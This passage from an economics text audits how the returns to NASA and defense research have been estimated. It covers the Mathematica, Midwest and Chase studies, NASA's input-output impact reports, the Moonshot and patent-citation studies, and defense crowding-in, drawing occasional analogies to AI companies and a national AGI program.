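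Now suppose that without the program the technology would have arrived three years later, and that the replacement would have come on the same date as before. The public would have missed only the first three years of benefits. The program's credit is therefore

2/1.05 + 2/1.05² + 2/1.05³ = $5.4 billion,

or 22 percent of the full discounted value. The answer depends heavily on the length of the delay:

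| How much earlier the program brought the technology | Credit ($ billion) | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 8% |
| 3 years | 5.4 | 22% |
| 5 years | 8.7 | 35% |
| 10 years | 15.4 | 62% |
| It would not have come within the 20 years | 24.9 | 100% |

The last row is the claim that the technology would not exist without the program, which amounts to a very long delay. Most arguments about spillovers are therefore about how many years earlier the technology arrived because of the program.

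The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the program cost $5 billion and the money was spent five years before the technology arrived. Discounted back to the date of spending, full credit is worth $19.5 billion and three years' credit is worth $4.3 billion. The program would look like an excellent investment on the first figure and, if it produced nothing else, a small loss on the second.

Technologies also take time to spread. If the annual benefit grew evenly to $2 billion over ten years, arriving three years early would still add $6 billion in total, but most of the gain would come later, so its discounted value would be about $4.4 billion.

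Rivals would probably replace any one frontier AI company within months. If losing the company delayed a technology of this value by six months, its credit would be about $1 billion. If nobody had built frontier models, the delay could be many years.

### The Mathematica study

In the 1970s, NASA paid the consulting firm Mathematica to estimate how much the country had gained from the agency's speeding up of four technologies. *Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976) compares two streams of benefits for each technology, one with NASA's involvement and one in which the same advances came later, and credits NASA with the difference in present value. The benefits were lower production costs and the extra value consumers put on better products. The firm asked technical experts outside NASA how long the delay would have been. Their opinions varied,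 so it calculated a minimum, a maximum and a "probable" benefit.

| Technology | What Mathematica measured | Probable credit to NASA ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | Gains to buyers, from a model of demand | 5,080 |
| Insulation for very cold liquids | Cheaper transport of liquid hydrogen, helium and nitrogen | 1,054 |
| NASTRAN, software for analyzing structures | Savings reported by users in telephone interviews | 701 |
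| Gas turbines | Fuel saved in generating electricity | 111 |

The total is about $7 billion in 1975 dollars. It covers 1975 to 1984, according to Hertzfeld in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*.

The method was a great improvement on a list of spinoffs, but nearly three-quarters of the total comes from chips, where NASA's effect is hardest to isolate. Mathematica assumed that other organizations would have done the same research if NASA had done none. On that assumption, the Air Force would still have bought chips for Minuteman, and manufacturers would still have gained experience by filling its large orders. If either agency's orders alone would have brought the price down, losing one agency's orders would have caused little delay, though losing both might have caused years of it. The Air Force could have commissioned a similar study and claimed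 many of the same years. NASA's effect is easier to isolate for NASTRAN, because NASA and its contractors developed the program and released it to the public in 1970.

Mathematica said it chose technologies for which data existed, NASA's role was well known and the benefits were likely to be large, and it warned readers not to infer the value of all NASA research from them. Hertzfeld, who reviewed the study a decade later, criticized such studies in general for usually picking only the "winners", much as NASA's *Spinoff* does.

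The study also left out costs. It compared the $7 billion with NASA's yearly budget, which was less than half as large, but one year's budget is a poor comparison because the research went back to the early 1960s or before. NASA spent about $29 billion between 1959 and 1969 alone, but that figure isn't right either, because it includes the moon landing and every technology that Mathematica did not study. Hertzfeld lists four costs that an analyst could set against a spinoff's benefits: transferring it to industry, the research project that produced it, the group of related projects, or the agency's entire spending. He thought one could make a good case for any of them.

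## Auditing a headline ratio of benefits to costs

A benefit-cost ratio is a program's estimated benefits divided by its estimated costs, usually quoted as dollars returned for each dollar spent. The best-known ratios for NASA are 7 to 1, published by the Midwest Research Institute in 1971, and 14 to 1, calculated by the forecasting firm Chase Econometric Associates a few years later. Both stayed in use for decades. NASA Watch's *NASA Cannot Answer a Simple Basic Question on Its Value* (2016) quotes a NASA paper that listed "ratios from around 7 up to a 23.4 multiplier effect", all from studies done between 1971 and 1997. A senior NASA official had been using 4 to 1, but NASA Watch could not find the source of that number.

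### How Midwest got 7 to 1

Midwest used a method that the economist Robert Solow had pioneered. It starts with the growth of national output and subtracts the part that more labor and more capital can explain. Economists call the remainder growth in total factor productivity, and they often treat it as a proxy for technical progress:

productivity growth = output growth − *a* × labor growth − (1 − *a*) × capital growth,

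where *a* is labor's share of national income. Suppose output grows by 4 percent in a year, labor by 1.5 percent and capital by 4 percent, and labor earns 70 percent of income. Labor then explains 1.05 points of the growth and capital 1.2 points, which leaves 1.75.

Hertzfeld explains that Midwest subtracted from this remainder the effects of changes in population, education, health, working hours and economies of scale, and credited the rest to research. It then used regression, which fits a line to data, to relate those gains to a weighted sum of past research spending. By this estimate, the $29 billion that NASA spent from 1959 to 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, or about $7 for every dollar.

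Midwest never measured the effect of NASA's research, though. It estimated the gains from all American research, public and private, and gave NASA a share in proportion to its spending. If *G* is the total gain, *R* is total research spending and *N* is NASA's part of it, then NASA's credit is *G* × *N*/*R*. Dividing by NASA's cost, *N*, gives

(*G* × *N*/*R*) / *N* = *G*/*R*.

NASA's spending cancels out of the ratio, so apart from differences in timing, the same calculation would have given 7 to 1 for any other research program, including one whose projects had all failed. The ratio is therefore an estimate for average American research rather than for NASA's in particular.

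It is a doubtful estimate even of that. Midwest credited research with whatever the other factors don't explain, so a shopkeeper's better way of arranging stock counts as a result of research. But Midwest also assumed that research stops producing benefits after 18 years, which pushed the ratio down, since later researchers can build on old knowledge indefinitely. *NASA's Economic Impact* (Cowing, 2010) reprints the Midwest analysts' admission that they were "unable to fully measure" the economic impact of the technology developed in the effort to reach the moon.

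### How Chase got 14 to 1

Chase tried to do what Midwest had not, which was to separate NASA's research from everyone else's. Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, sets out the method. Chase worked under a NASA contract and proceeded in four steps:

1. It estimated technical progress for each year from 1960 to 1974, using a calculation like the one above. For output it used potential gross national product (GNP), an estimate of what the country would have produced at full employment.
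2. It ran a regression to explain the yearly changes in technical progress. The explanatory factors were NASA's research spending, other research spending, the mix of high- and low-technology industries, and how close the economy was to full capacity.
3. It allowed for delay. In the version it chose, research had no effect for two years, its yearly contribution peaked in the fifth year, and the contributions ended by the eighth.
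4. It used the result to project how much extra GNP an additional dollar of NASA research would produce.

A dollar spent in 1975 was projected to add 26 cents to GNP in 1979, 96 cents in 1980, and so on up to $4.26 in 1984 and every year after that. The six yearly gains through 1984 add up to exactly $14, a ratio of 14 to 1. But 1984 is an arbitrary place to stop. Extending the same projection to 1990 would raise the ratio to almost 40 to 1, while keeping the 1984 limit and discounting future benefits at 5 percent a year would lower it to less than 10 to 1.

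Chase also fed its result into a model of the whole economy, to capture the effects of higher spending and lower prices. Several very different ratios therefore come from the same equation:

| What the ratio compares | Dollars per dollar |
|---|---|
| Extra GNP in 1984 alone, from $1 spent once in 1975 | 4.26 |
| Extra GNP from 1975 to 1984, from $1 spent once in 1975 | 14 |
| Extra GNP from 1975 to 1984, from $1 spent in each of those ten years | 3.4 |
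| The same, with effects on the wider economy | 8.3 |
| Extra GNP in 1984 alone, with those wider effects, divided by one year's spending | 23 |

The last row is misleading as a rate of return because the country would have spent ten dollars by then, not one. That row is presumably the source of the 23.4 in NASA's list.

The regression itself raises bigger doubts. Its coefficients imply that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity nearly six times as much as a dollar of other research. NASA made a similar claim in a book about the Space Shuttle, reproduced in American Spacecraft's *Economic Impacts of Space Shuttle*, where it wrote that recent evidence showed space programs having a "more potent effect on the economy" than most other research. But Midwest got its answer by assuming that NASA's research was no different from other research, so if Chase was right, Midwest's main assumption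 was badly wrong. People who quote 7 and 14 together, as though two independent studies had roughly agreed, are combining results that contradict each other.

Fifteen years is also very little data for separating the effects of four factors. NASA's budget had one steep rise and one steep fall in that period, so anything else that rose and fell at similar times could look like an effect of NASA. The business cycle is an obvious candidate, and Hertzfeld thought the equation's results came mainly from the measure of spare capacity, not from research.

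Chase had also tried about 60 versions of the equation before choosing the one it considered best. With enough attempts, an impressive result can turn up by luck. If research had no effect and a firm ran 60 independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. Chase's true risk was lower because its 60 versions used much the same data and so were not independent. But the usual tests of significance assume that an analyst chose the equation in advance, and Chase chose its equation only after trying the alternatives.

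### What happened when others checked

Senator William Proxmire, a critic of government waste, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to review Chase's work. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) focuses on the claim that spending an extra $1 billion a year would raise GNP by $23 billion in 1984. The auditors noted that $21 billion of this gain would come from better technology and productivity, and that this part depended on the regression. They considered the study useful exploratory research but not convincing evidence of such large benefits. They also found that the equation's results shifted a good deal when they changed its details.

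In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the exercise with more years of data. Chase could not reproduce the original study exactly, because the government had since revised the underlying statistics. It also found that some of its earlier variables did not measure what they were supposed to. After it made minor corrections, the effect of NASA's research on productivity was no longer statistically different from zero.

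The Bureau of Labor Statistics also studied the question at NASA's request, estimating a separate equation for each of 52 industries. It found that NASA's research had a positive effect in 3 industries, an effect indistinguishable from zero in 16, and a negative effect in 33. The bureau tested each result at the 90 percent confidence level, so even if the true effect were zero everywhere, about five industries would show an effect by chance, two or three in each direction. Chance could therefore account for the 3 positive results. There are far too many negative results to explain the same way, but it is hard to believe that space research made workers less productive in most of these industries.

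The bureau doubted its data because the period it studied, 1960 to 1975, began near the top of a business cycle and ended near the bottom, and changes in NASA's stock of capital happened to move in the opposite direction from changes in labor productivity. NASA's spending may also have reflected how much the government was buying rather than how much anyone was learning. These are equally good reasons to dismiss the negative results and to distrust Chase's positive one, which came from almost the same years and a similar method.

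NASA's research may still have benefited the economy. An estimate is "not statistically different from zero" when its margin of error includes zero, but a wide margin can include large benefits too. Suppose an analyst estimates that each dollar returns $2, give or take $6. That range runs from a loss of $4 to a gain of $8, so the analyst could rule out a ratio of 14 to 1 but not zero or 7 to 1.

The margin was bound to be wide in NASA's case. American GNP was about $1,530 billion in 1975, so even an outstandingly successful program that raised it by $4 billion a year would have changed the total by only about a quarter of 1 percent. Hertzfeld points out that NASA's research budget was itself about that share of GNP, and that the error in measuring GNP was larger. The rerun removed the evidence for a return of 14 to 1 but did not establish the true return.

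Anyone who tried to find the effect of one AI company's research in national productivity figures would face the same difficulty. Finding no effect, or finding a very large one after many attempts, would be weak evidence about whether the company's claims are true.

### How the choice of costs drives the answer

Other analysts studied particular companies or products instead of national statistics. A team at Louis Pasteur University in Strasbourg did this for the European Space Agency (ESA) in 1978. The researchers interviewed firms that accounted for more than 80 percent of contractor participation in the agency's program, asked what the work had been worth to them, and divided the total by the value of the contracts. They got a ratio of 2.7 to 1 for 1960 to 1980, using the firms' own forecasts for the last few years.

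About two-thirds of these benefits arose outside the firms' space business. The largest category, at 35 percent, was the value of skilled teams and what they had learned. About another quarter came from extra sales, partly because meeting the standards for space equipment impressed other customers. This is evidence that contractors learn things they can apply elsewhere. But the gains went to companies the agency was paying, so the ratio does not measure spillovers to the public. It also leaves out the agency's running costs and any business that competitors lost. The Strasbourg team did not regard 2.7 to 1 as a full return on investment, though Hertzfeld found that many later writers treated it as one.

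The consulting firm Mathtech produced much higher ratios in 1977, when it studied nine of the more successful products to come out of NASA's technology transfer program:

| Product | Benefits per dollar of cost |
|---|---|
| Zinc-rich coatings | 340 |
| Nickel-zinc battery | 68 |
| Laser cataract tool | 41 |
| Human tissue stimulator | 10 |
| Burn diagnosis | 8 |
| Meal systems | 6 |
| Cardiac pacemaker | 4 |
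| Firefighter's breathing system | 4 |
| Track-train dynamics | 3 |

Some of the spread reflects market size, since many more people buy paint than firefighting equipment. But all nine ratios are higher because the denominator leaves out what NASA spent to develop each technology. Mathtech counted only the cost of adapting the technology and transferring it to industry. It reasoned that NASA would have done the original research for its missions anyway, so the transfer program should be judged only against its own costs.

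That is a sensible way to decide whether to keep a technology transfer office. It cannot justify the space program, as an invented coating worth $34 million to the public makes clear:

| Cost in the denominator | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring the coating to industry | $100,000 | 340 to 1 |
| The research project that produced it | $5 million | 6.8 to 1 |
| The group of related projects | $100 million | 0.34 to 1 |

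All three ratios are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A promoter who wants money for the whole group of projects should not quote the first one. It would also be unfair for a critic to charge the entire $100 million to one coating if the other projects produced something useful too.

The same choice arises with a hospital's AI tool. Adapting an existing model might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas developing that model might have cost hundreds of millions. The adaptation cost is the right figure for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool. A government deciding whether to subsidize the next frontier model needs to compare the cost of that new model with the benefit of whatever the tool could not have done with the old one.

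Hertzfeld thought nobody should express the return on government research as a single ratio. That seems too strict for a narrow decision such as Mathtech's, but it is good advice for a whole agency.

### NASA's current impact reports

NASA now publishes a different kind of number, an estimate of the economic activity it supports. In *NASA Economic Impact Study 2023*, Zelalem, Drucker and Sonmez (2024) estimate that the agency's activities supported $75.6 billion of output, 304,803 jobs and $9.6 billion in taxes in the 2023 fiscal year. All three work at the University of Illinois Chicago, and NASA staff managed the study and supplied much of its data. NASA announced the result as a "$75.6 Billion Boost to US Economy", and its website still cited the figure in 2026. The Space.com article *NASA generated $76 billion for US economy in 2023, report says* described the output as "about three times"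 as large as the agency's $25.4 billion budget. Futurism called the comparison a convincing rebuff to people who think NASA gets too much money.

The estimate comes from an input-output model, which is a table of what industries buy from one another. Analysts use it to project how spending in one industry supports jobs and sales in others. Suppose NASA orders a $100 million rocket. The rocket maker buys $50 million of parts, and the parts maker buys $20 million of metal:

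| Firm | Sales ($ million) | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket maker | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Parts maker | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Metal producer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 70 | 100 |

"Output" in these models means total sales, which here come to $170 million. That figure counts the metal three times, first when its producer sells it, then in the price of the parts, and again in the price of the rocket. Value added, which is sales minus purchases from other firms, avoids this repetition and corresponds to gross domestic product. Here it is $100 million, the same amount NASA paid.

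A full model has hundreds of industries and follows the purchases through every round. If *f* is the list of initial purchases and *A* is the table of what each industry buys per dollar of its own sales, then total output is

*x* = *f* + *Af* + *A*²*f* + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Analysts usually add household spending, because workers at NASA and its suppliers use their wages to buy groceries and haircuts. They call NASA's own activity the direct effect, purchases along the supply chain the indirect effect, and the spending of wages and profits the induced effect.

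NASA spent $26.8 billion on wages and purchases in 2023, so the modeled output comes to about $2.80 per dollar spent. The estimated labor income supported by that spending, $27.6 billion, is much closer to what NASA spent. Another result is that every NASA job supports at least 16 others. Zelalem and colleagues warn that such multipliers are unusually large because everything NASA buys is counted as an indirect effect, so an engineer who works full time on a NASA contract at an aerospace company counts as one of the 16.

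The headline figures can also change for reasons unrelated to NASA's performance. NASA (2022) reported $71.2 billion of output and more than 339,600 jobs for the 2021 fiscal year. In 2023, output was 6 percent higher but jobs were 10 percent lower. One likely reason is that output per worker is higher in the newer industry data, so the same spending supports fewer jobs.

These models are useful for tracing where money goes. Ten states account for 90 percent of NASA's estimated effect on jobs, and a legislator could use the results to see which industries a small budget cut would hit. The multipliers are meant for small changes, since a large one could alter how industries buy from each other. The estimates are of jobs "supported" rather than "created" because many of the jobs would have existed without NASA.

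But the model does not estimate what people would otherwise have done with the money. If Congress had spent the same $26.8 billion on bridges, or left it with taxpayers, an input-output model would have produced a large total for that too. Chase had made such a comparison in the less famous half of its study. It prepared two forecasts for 1975 with the same total federal spending, but one moved $1 billion to NASA from other nondefense programs. Real GNP was the same in both, at $820.7 billion in 1958 dollars. The shift added 20,000 manufacturing jobs overall, as missile and aircraft makers hired more people and industries such as printing, furniture and shipbuilding employed fewer, according to Evans.

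The model also does not measure knowledge. In the model, a mission that fails on the launchpad has the same economic impact as one that makes a great discovery if they cost the same and buy from the same suppliers. The $75.6 billion is therefore mostly an estimate of activity connected with NASA's spending, and provides almost no information about spillovers from its research. The same limits apply when industry reports use these models to promote data centers.

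### Questions to ask about a ratio

Anyone who comes across a figure for dollars returned per dollar spent, whether for a space agency or an AI company, can check it with five questions:

1. Who paid for the study, and did the people who stood to gain also supply the data?
2. Which costs are in the denominator, and do they match the decision at hand?
3. How did the analysts choose the successes they counted or the equation they reported?
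4. What would have happened to the money, the workers and the technology without the program?
5. Has anyone repeated the calculation with newer data, and did the result survive?

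## Comparing places and industries: the economic effect of the moon program

Chase tried to find NASA's effect in only 15 years of national statistics. Comparing many places and industries provides far more evidence, because some received a great deal of NASA's money and others almost none. The economists Shawn Kantor of Florida State University and Alexander Whalley of the University of Calgary made such a comparison for the space race in *Moonshot* (2025), published in the American Economic Review. The US National Science Foundation and Canadian funders, not NASA, paid for the work.

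### Finding a fair comparison

Simply comparing the counties that won NASA contracts with those that did not would be misleading, because NASA looked for the most capable contractors, and capable firms might have grown quickly anyway. When members of Congress complained that a handful of states got most of the money, NASA replied that it chose contractors for their competence, not their location. If the aircraft makers of Los Angeles were already about to boom, a simple comparison would make their growth look like an effect of NASA's spending.

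Kantor and Whalley therefore needed to predict where NASA's money would go without using NASA's own choices. They used the CIA's regular intelligence estimates of Soviet space technology, which the government later declassified. Soviet engineers had to solve many of the same problems as American ones, but they had no reason to favor technologies in which American companies showed promise. The CIA's reports therefore described what space work required, regardless of where American industry was strong.

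The economists then proceeded in four steps:

1. They extracted scientific terms from CIA reports written after 1958.
2. They searched for the same terms in US patents from before 1958 and scored each patent for its similarity to the reports.
3. They combined the scores for each county-industry, meaning one industry in one county, such as electronics in Los Angeles County. Those above the median counted as capable of space work before the race began.
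4. They compared how the high-scoring and low-scoring county-industries developed between 1947 and 1992.

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), an earlier version of the study, covers 86 urban counties and 19 manufacturing industries. Two of the industries, transportation equipment and electronics, received 89 percent of NASA's contractor spending, and Kantor and Whalley call them the space industries.

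High-scoring places might have grown faster for a reason unrelated to space, such as having more inventive people. To remove effects of that kind, the economists also looked at industries that NASA hardly used. In an invented example, output grows as follows over a decade:

| | High-scoring | Low-scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space industries | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Other industries | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

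High-scoring places have a 5-point advantage even in industries with little connection to space. Subtracting that advantage from 45 leaves 40 points as the estimated effect of the space race. Economists call this method a triple difference because it compares before with after, high-scoring places with low-scoring ones, and space industries with others.

The method assumes that the high-scoring space industries would not have pulled ahead without NASA. Nobody can test this directly, but the indirect evidence is encouraging. These industries did not pull ahead between 1947 and 1958, and after 1958 NASA spent about $80 million more in them, at 1958 prices. Kantor and Whalley also adjusted for military spending, education and the number of research scientists, and the results hardly changed. The military adjustment matters most because many of the same companies built missiles, but it is the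 least certain because the Army and Navy usually let contractors own their patents, and the records miss many of them.

### What happened to the recipients

NASA's contractors grew a great deal. In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an edited podcast interview, Kantor put the gains at 35 to 50 percent in employment, output and capital compared with other places and industries. The 2023 version has a breakdown, converted here from logarithms to percentages:

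| Effect on space industries in high-scoring places | 1959–1972 | 1973–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +42% | +46% |
| Employment | +52% | +43% |
| Capital | +36% | +75% |
| Total factor productivity | −4% | −2% |

The gains lasted long after the last moon landing in 1972, but NASA's extra spending in these places also stayed about as high as before. If contractors had learned things in the 1960s that made them steadily better, their output should have grown faster than the spending, and it did not. Whalley said in the interview that one might expect a general-purpose technology, such as computers or AI, to have larger effects later, once firms had learned to use it. He and Kantor saw little sign of this from the moon program by 1992.

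The productivity figures are the most informative about spillovers. The contractors became much bigger, but neither figure shows a statistically significant change in how much they produced from each worker and machine. Unlike the estimates from the rerun of Chase's study, these are fairly precise, and their margins of error rule out a gain of more than about 2 percent during the space race and 4 percent afterward.

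Because this measure is based on the value of sales, it can miss improvements that companies pass on to customers through lower prices. A chipmaker that cut its price from $20 to $1 could do a lot of good without appearing much more productive in its own accounts.

Kantor and Whalley also looked for benefits beyond the contractors and found little sign that other industries in the same counties, or neighboring counties, gained. The evidence about other counties is less precise, though. In the 2023 version, being well connected to space-capable places elsewhere raised a space industry's value added by an estimated 5 percent during the race, but the margin of error ran from a 7 percent loss to an 18 percent gain, so a moderate benefit is possible.

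Some of the growth in space-capable places also came at the expense of other places. Inventors in space industries moved toward the space-capable places, as did many NASA staff. Only about 10 percent of the 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators at the new Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston came from the area. Such moves can help a city without any gain to the country. Kantor and Whalley concluded that the effects of migration and any benefits to other places roughly canceled out, and that their local estimates were therefore a reasonable guide to the national effect.

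### Thirty cents on the dollar

A fiscal multiplier is the extra output produced for each extra dollar of government spending. The published estimate for NASA's contracts is about 0.3, so a $100 million contract raised local output by about $30 million.

NASA's report for 2023 implies about $2.80 of output per dollar, more than nine times Kantor and Whalley's estimate. The gap arises mainly because NASA also counts sales that would have happened anyway, while Kantor and Whalley tried to count only the output that would not otherwise have existed.

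With a multiplier of 0.3, if a county makes $100 million of rocket engines for NASA, its total output rises by only $30 million. NASA still gets all the engines, but the county must be making $70 million less of other things. That is plausible for the 1960s, when the economy was growing and good engineers had other work to do. Subcontracting may also explain part of the shortfall. The NASA data record where the main contractor did its work, but a company in Los Angeles could spend part of its contract on parts from Ohio. Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2026), in *Subcontracting in Federal Spending*, study this problem for defense contracts, which now have better subcontracting records.

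Florida State University compares the 0.3 with a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. This comparison may favor NASA, because estimates for particular places tend to be higher than estimates for the whole country. A place that receives federal money doesn't have to pay all the taxes that fund it. The 2023 version cited a survey by economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich that supported a local multiplier of 1.8. By either standard, NASA's contracts were a weak way to stimulate the economy.

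### Why the estimate fell from 1.6

The 2023 version reported a multiplier of 1.6, which people still cite although it is obsolete. That version described "meaningful economic effects" on the space industries, while the 2025 version described "only modest economic effects".

The growth estimates do not explain the change, because the 35 to 50 percent that Kantor gave for the published study matches most of the earlier figures. The difference probably lies in how the authors turned percentages into dollars. In 2023 they calculated

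multiplier = (growth effect × average value added × ratio of output to value added) / extra NASA spending.

For the multiplier to fall from 1.6 to 0.3 with the same growth effect, the rest of the numerator would have to shrink by about four-fifths, or the extra spending would have to be about five times as large. The ratio of output to value added could explain part of the gap, since output counts suppliers' sales more than once. But if output were twice value added, leaving out this ratio would only halve the multiplier, to 0.8.

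The estimate of extra spending is also fragile. Economists often study percentage changes by taking logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, and NASA spent nothing in many county-industries. Kantor and Whalley instead used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which accepts zeros but gives results that depend on the units. A rise from zero to $1 million counts as 0.9 when spending is in millions of dollars and as 14.5 when it is in dollars. Converting such a coefficient back into money can easily produce an estimate that is wrong by a large factor.

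The 2023 version also estimated a social return of 77 percent a year on NASA's contractor spending. That figure was calculated from the same kinds of output and spending estimates as the old multiplier, so it is unsafe to quote as a current result.

### What the comparison leaves out

The study covers NASA's payments to manufacturers. These made up most of the program, since contractors employed 90 percent of its workers in 1965, but some of the research most likely to help outsiders took place elsewhere. Universities employed only 1.7 percent of the workers but may have made a much larger share of the scientific discoveries. The study also leaves out NASA's own centers. It captures the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's work on digital images, which doctors later adapted, only where that work raised a manufacturer's output.

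Some evidence suggests that government laboratories affect their surroundings differently from contractors. In *Local Returns to Federal Innovation Investment*, Helper, Makan and Shoag (2026) studied the national laboratories and found no detectable drop in productivity among the former collaborators of scientists who relocated. They regard their estimates of the local return as a lower bound on what investments designed for local development could achieve. The result is a reason not to apply the 0.3 figure to every kind of public research, although the national laboratories are not NASA centers.

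Services are another large gap in the data. A communications satellite can benefit broadcasters, shipping lines and telephone customers without raising any factory's output. The data also end in 1992. *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026) found that the biggest surge in space patents came in the 1990s, mostly in satellites and communications. The paper links the timing to government decisions that created a market, such as allocating radio frequencies and licensing private operators, but stresses that the patents cannot prove the cause. Apollo may have helped make that industry possible, but so did military satellites and two decades of later work.

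The study also leaves out benefits abroad. This is reasonable for a study of American growth, but it would be a serious omission in a test of OpenAI's promise to benefit "all of humanity".

Comparing places cannot detect benefits that reached all of them equally. Once large government orders had made chips cheaper, a computer maker far from any NASA contractor could buy them for the same price as one next door. Both would gain, so comparing them would show no effect. Kantor and Whalley also compared the space industries with other industries nationwide and found that the space industries had become larger but not more productive. That comparison could detect gains from knowledge that spread within an industry, but not from cheaper products that helped every industry, and other events in the same industries could have distorted it. National data can capture these wider benefits. ITIF's *CHIPS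 Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) reports estimated returns of 140 to 210 percent for nondefense research as a whole, including NASA's.

Most of these omissions make the estimate too low, which is why the 2023 figure was described as a lower bound. But the multiplier also leaves out the effects of the taxes or borrowing that paid for the contracts, which could make the net benefit smaller.

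### A higher estimate from patent citations

Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025) reach a much more favorable result in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier* than Kantor and Whalley do in *Moonshot*. They estimate that a dollar of space spending in the 1960s eventually added $2.20 to national output after discounting, or $6.00 without it. They consider Kantor and Whalley's focus on local manufacturing too narrow to capture knowledge that spreads slowly and through other industries.

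Their evidence comes from more than 7.5 million US patents and the roughly 71 million citations among them. A patent usually cites earlier patents on related inventions. If a patent for a telephone network cites one for a satellite, the economists treat this as a sign that knowledge passed from the space industry to the rest of the economy. They also count indirect links, using PageRank, the method Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A patent gets a high score if it cites space patents or other high-scoring patents. By this measure, other industries' dependence on space technology peaked at 9.6 percent in early 1965 and had fallen to about 6 percent by 2011.

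Corrado and colleagues then put these figures into a model of the economy in which space technology can raise productivity elsewhere. In the model, under 1960s conditions, a 1 percent rise in space production permanently raised national output by about 0.005 percent. From the 1980s onward, the effect was about half as large.

The 30 cents is the extra output in the places and industries that received the money, at about the time they received it, while the $2.20 adds up gains across the whole country over the long run. Both could be right if most of the benefit reached industries that never dealt with NASA. But discounting removes nearly two-thirds of the $6.00, so much of the supposed gain must come many years after the spending, when the estimate depends heavily on the model.

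Citations are good evidence that an invention was relevant to later inventors, wherever they lived. Kantor and Whalley's method cannot trace these connections. Earlier work on NASA's own patents also suggests that its inventions were useful to later inventors. Adam Jaffe and two colleagues found that these patents were unusually broad and influential until the late 1970s, as Corrado and colleagues report. But Jaffe's team also found that the spillovers were concentrated in a few areas with federal laboratories, including California, Texas and Alabama, according to Gaetani and Whalley.

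A patent citation cannot show what would have happened without the earlier invention. Suppose the hospital filter maker from the opening example cites the space agency's water purifier in a patent. The citation suggests a connection, but it does not show how much the maker saved or how long it would otherwise have waited for the design. Lawyers and patent examiners also add citations to inventions that the inventor may never have seen. People who use an idea without patenting anything, such as the engineers who ran NASA's NASTRAN software, do not appear in the citation data.

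These citations are even harder to credit to the moon program because Corrado and colleagues identify space patents by an industry category, aerospace products and parts, that also includes ordinary aircraft. A patent can also attract many citations without producing much economic value. One of the most influential patents in their data, owned by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, is a 1973 design for collecting solar power in space and sending it to Earth. Fifty years later, nobody was selling electricity from such a system.

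A more serious problem is that the share of patents that came from the space industry peaked in the second quarter of 1960, a year before President Kennedy committed the country to landing on the moon. The economists dated patents by when the government granted them, so the inventions were even older. The dependence of other industries peaked in early 1965, when many newly granted patents would also have drawn on work from before Apollo. The high returns of the 1960s may therefore have come more from the aircraft and missile research of the 1950s than from NASA. The study supports the view that aerospace research spread widely, but it is weak evidence for a return of $2.20 on the moon program.

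### Judging a mission by its own value

Kantor told the American Economic Association that the space race combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". He would expect funding for basic science to spill over more. That explanation fits the lack of productivity gains, but it remains a hypothesis because the study did not compare the two kinds of research. Speeding up an idea can also be worth a lot, as the case of integrated circuits suggests.

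Whalley's practical advice does not depend on that explanation. For any program with a specific goal, Whalley said, "you want to think about the value of completing the mission" rather than count on general spillovers. For Apollo, that means asking how much it was worth to put people on the moon and bring them home.

The multiplier gives a rough idea of how high that value had to be. If each dollar of contracts displaced about 70 cents of other output, the contracts were worthwhile if Americans valued what NASA bought at more than 70 cents on the dollar, ignoring the cost of raising taxes and any benefits the study missed. Economic growth alone gave people little reason to support Apollo, but someone who thought beating the Soviet Union was worth the full price could support it without believing in any spillovers.

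The same reasoning applies to the proposed national AGI program. Its backers need to explain what American leadership in AGI would be worth to the public and how likely the program is to achieve it. On the best local evidence, Apollo's effect on the economy was too small to make up for a mission that is not worth its cost.

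## Measuring the returns to defense research

Kantor and Whalley studied a civilian program, but backers of a national AGI program often want to model it on a military one. Defense also received 57 percent of the US government's research funding in 2016, or $78.1 billion (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*). Officials chose those projects mainly for military reasons, so any gain in civilian productivity was a by-product. Economists have measured that gain in several ways, and their estimates range from a large gain to no detectable gain.

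### Whether defense money attracts private research

Military research can reduce private research by drawing on the same scarce specialists. If a country has a fixed number of radar engineers, a new defense project has to hire them away from other work. Economists call this crowding out. Military research can also increase private research, which is called crowding in. A laboratory that a company sets up for an air force contract can also serve its civilian projects, and the engineers keep what they have learned. The contract also provides cash to companies that have trouble borrowing for risky research. Rivals may then do more research of their own to keep up.

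In the published version of the paper, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, companies in that industry spent 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research, an effect called crowding in. They used data on industries in countries belonging to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. In the earlier version, the OECD data covered 26 countries and 26 industries from 1987 to 2009.

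Simply comparing industries that get more and less public money would be misleading, because governments often help industries that are struggling or already doing well. Moretti and his coauthors therefore looked for changes in funding that had little to do with an industry's prospects. Wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government raise and lower a country's defense research budget, which affects aerospace far more than textiles. The economists multiplied each country's defense research budget by an industry's expected share, based on American and French patterns. If the budget rose by $1 billion and aerospace's expected share was 40 percent, they predicted $400 million more for aerospace, whatever the government actually gave it. They used only the changes in public funding that this prediction could explain.

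Moretti and colleagues calculated that an extra public dollar brought in about $6 of private research on average. That figure is easy to misuse, because what they estimated was a relationship between percentages. Converting it to dollars requires the ratio of private to public research:

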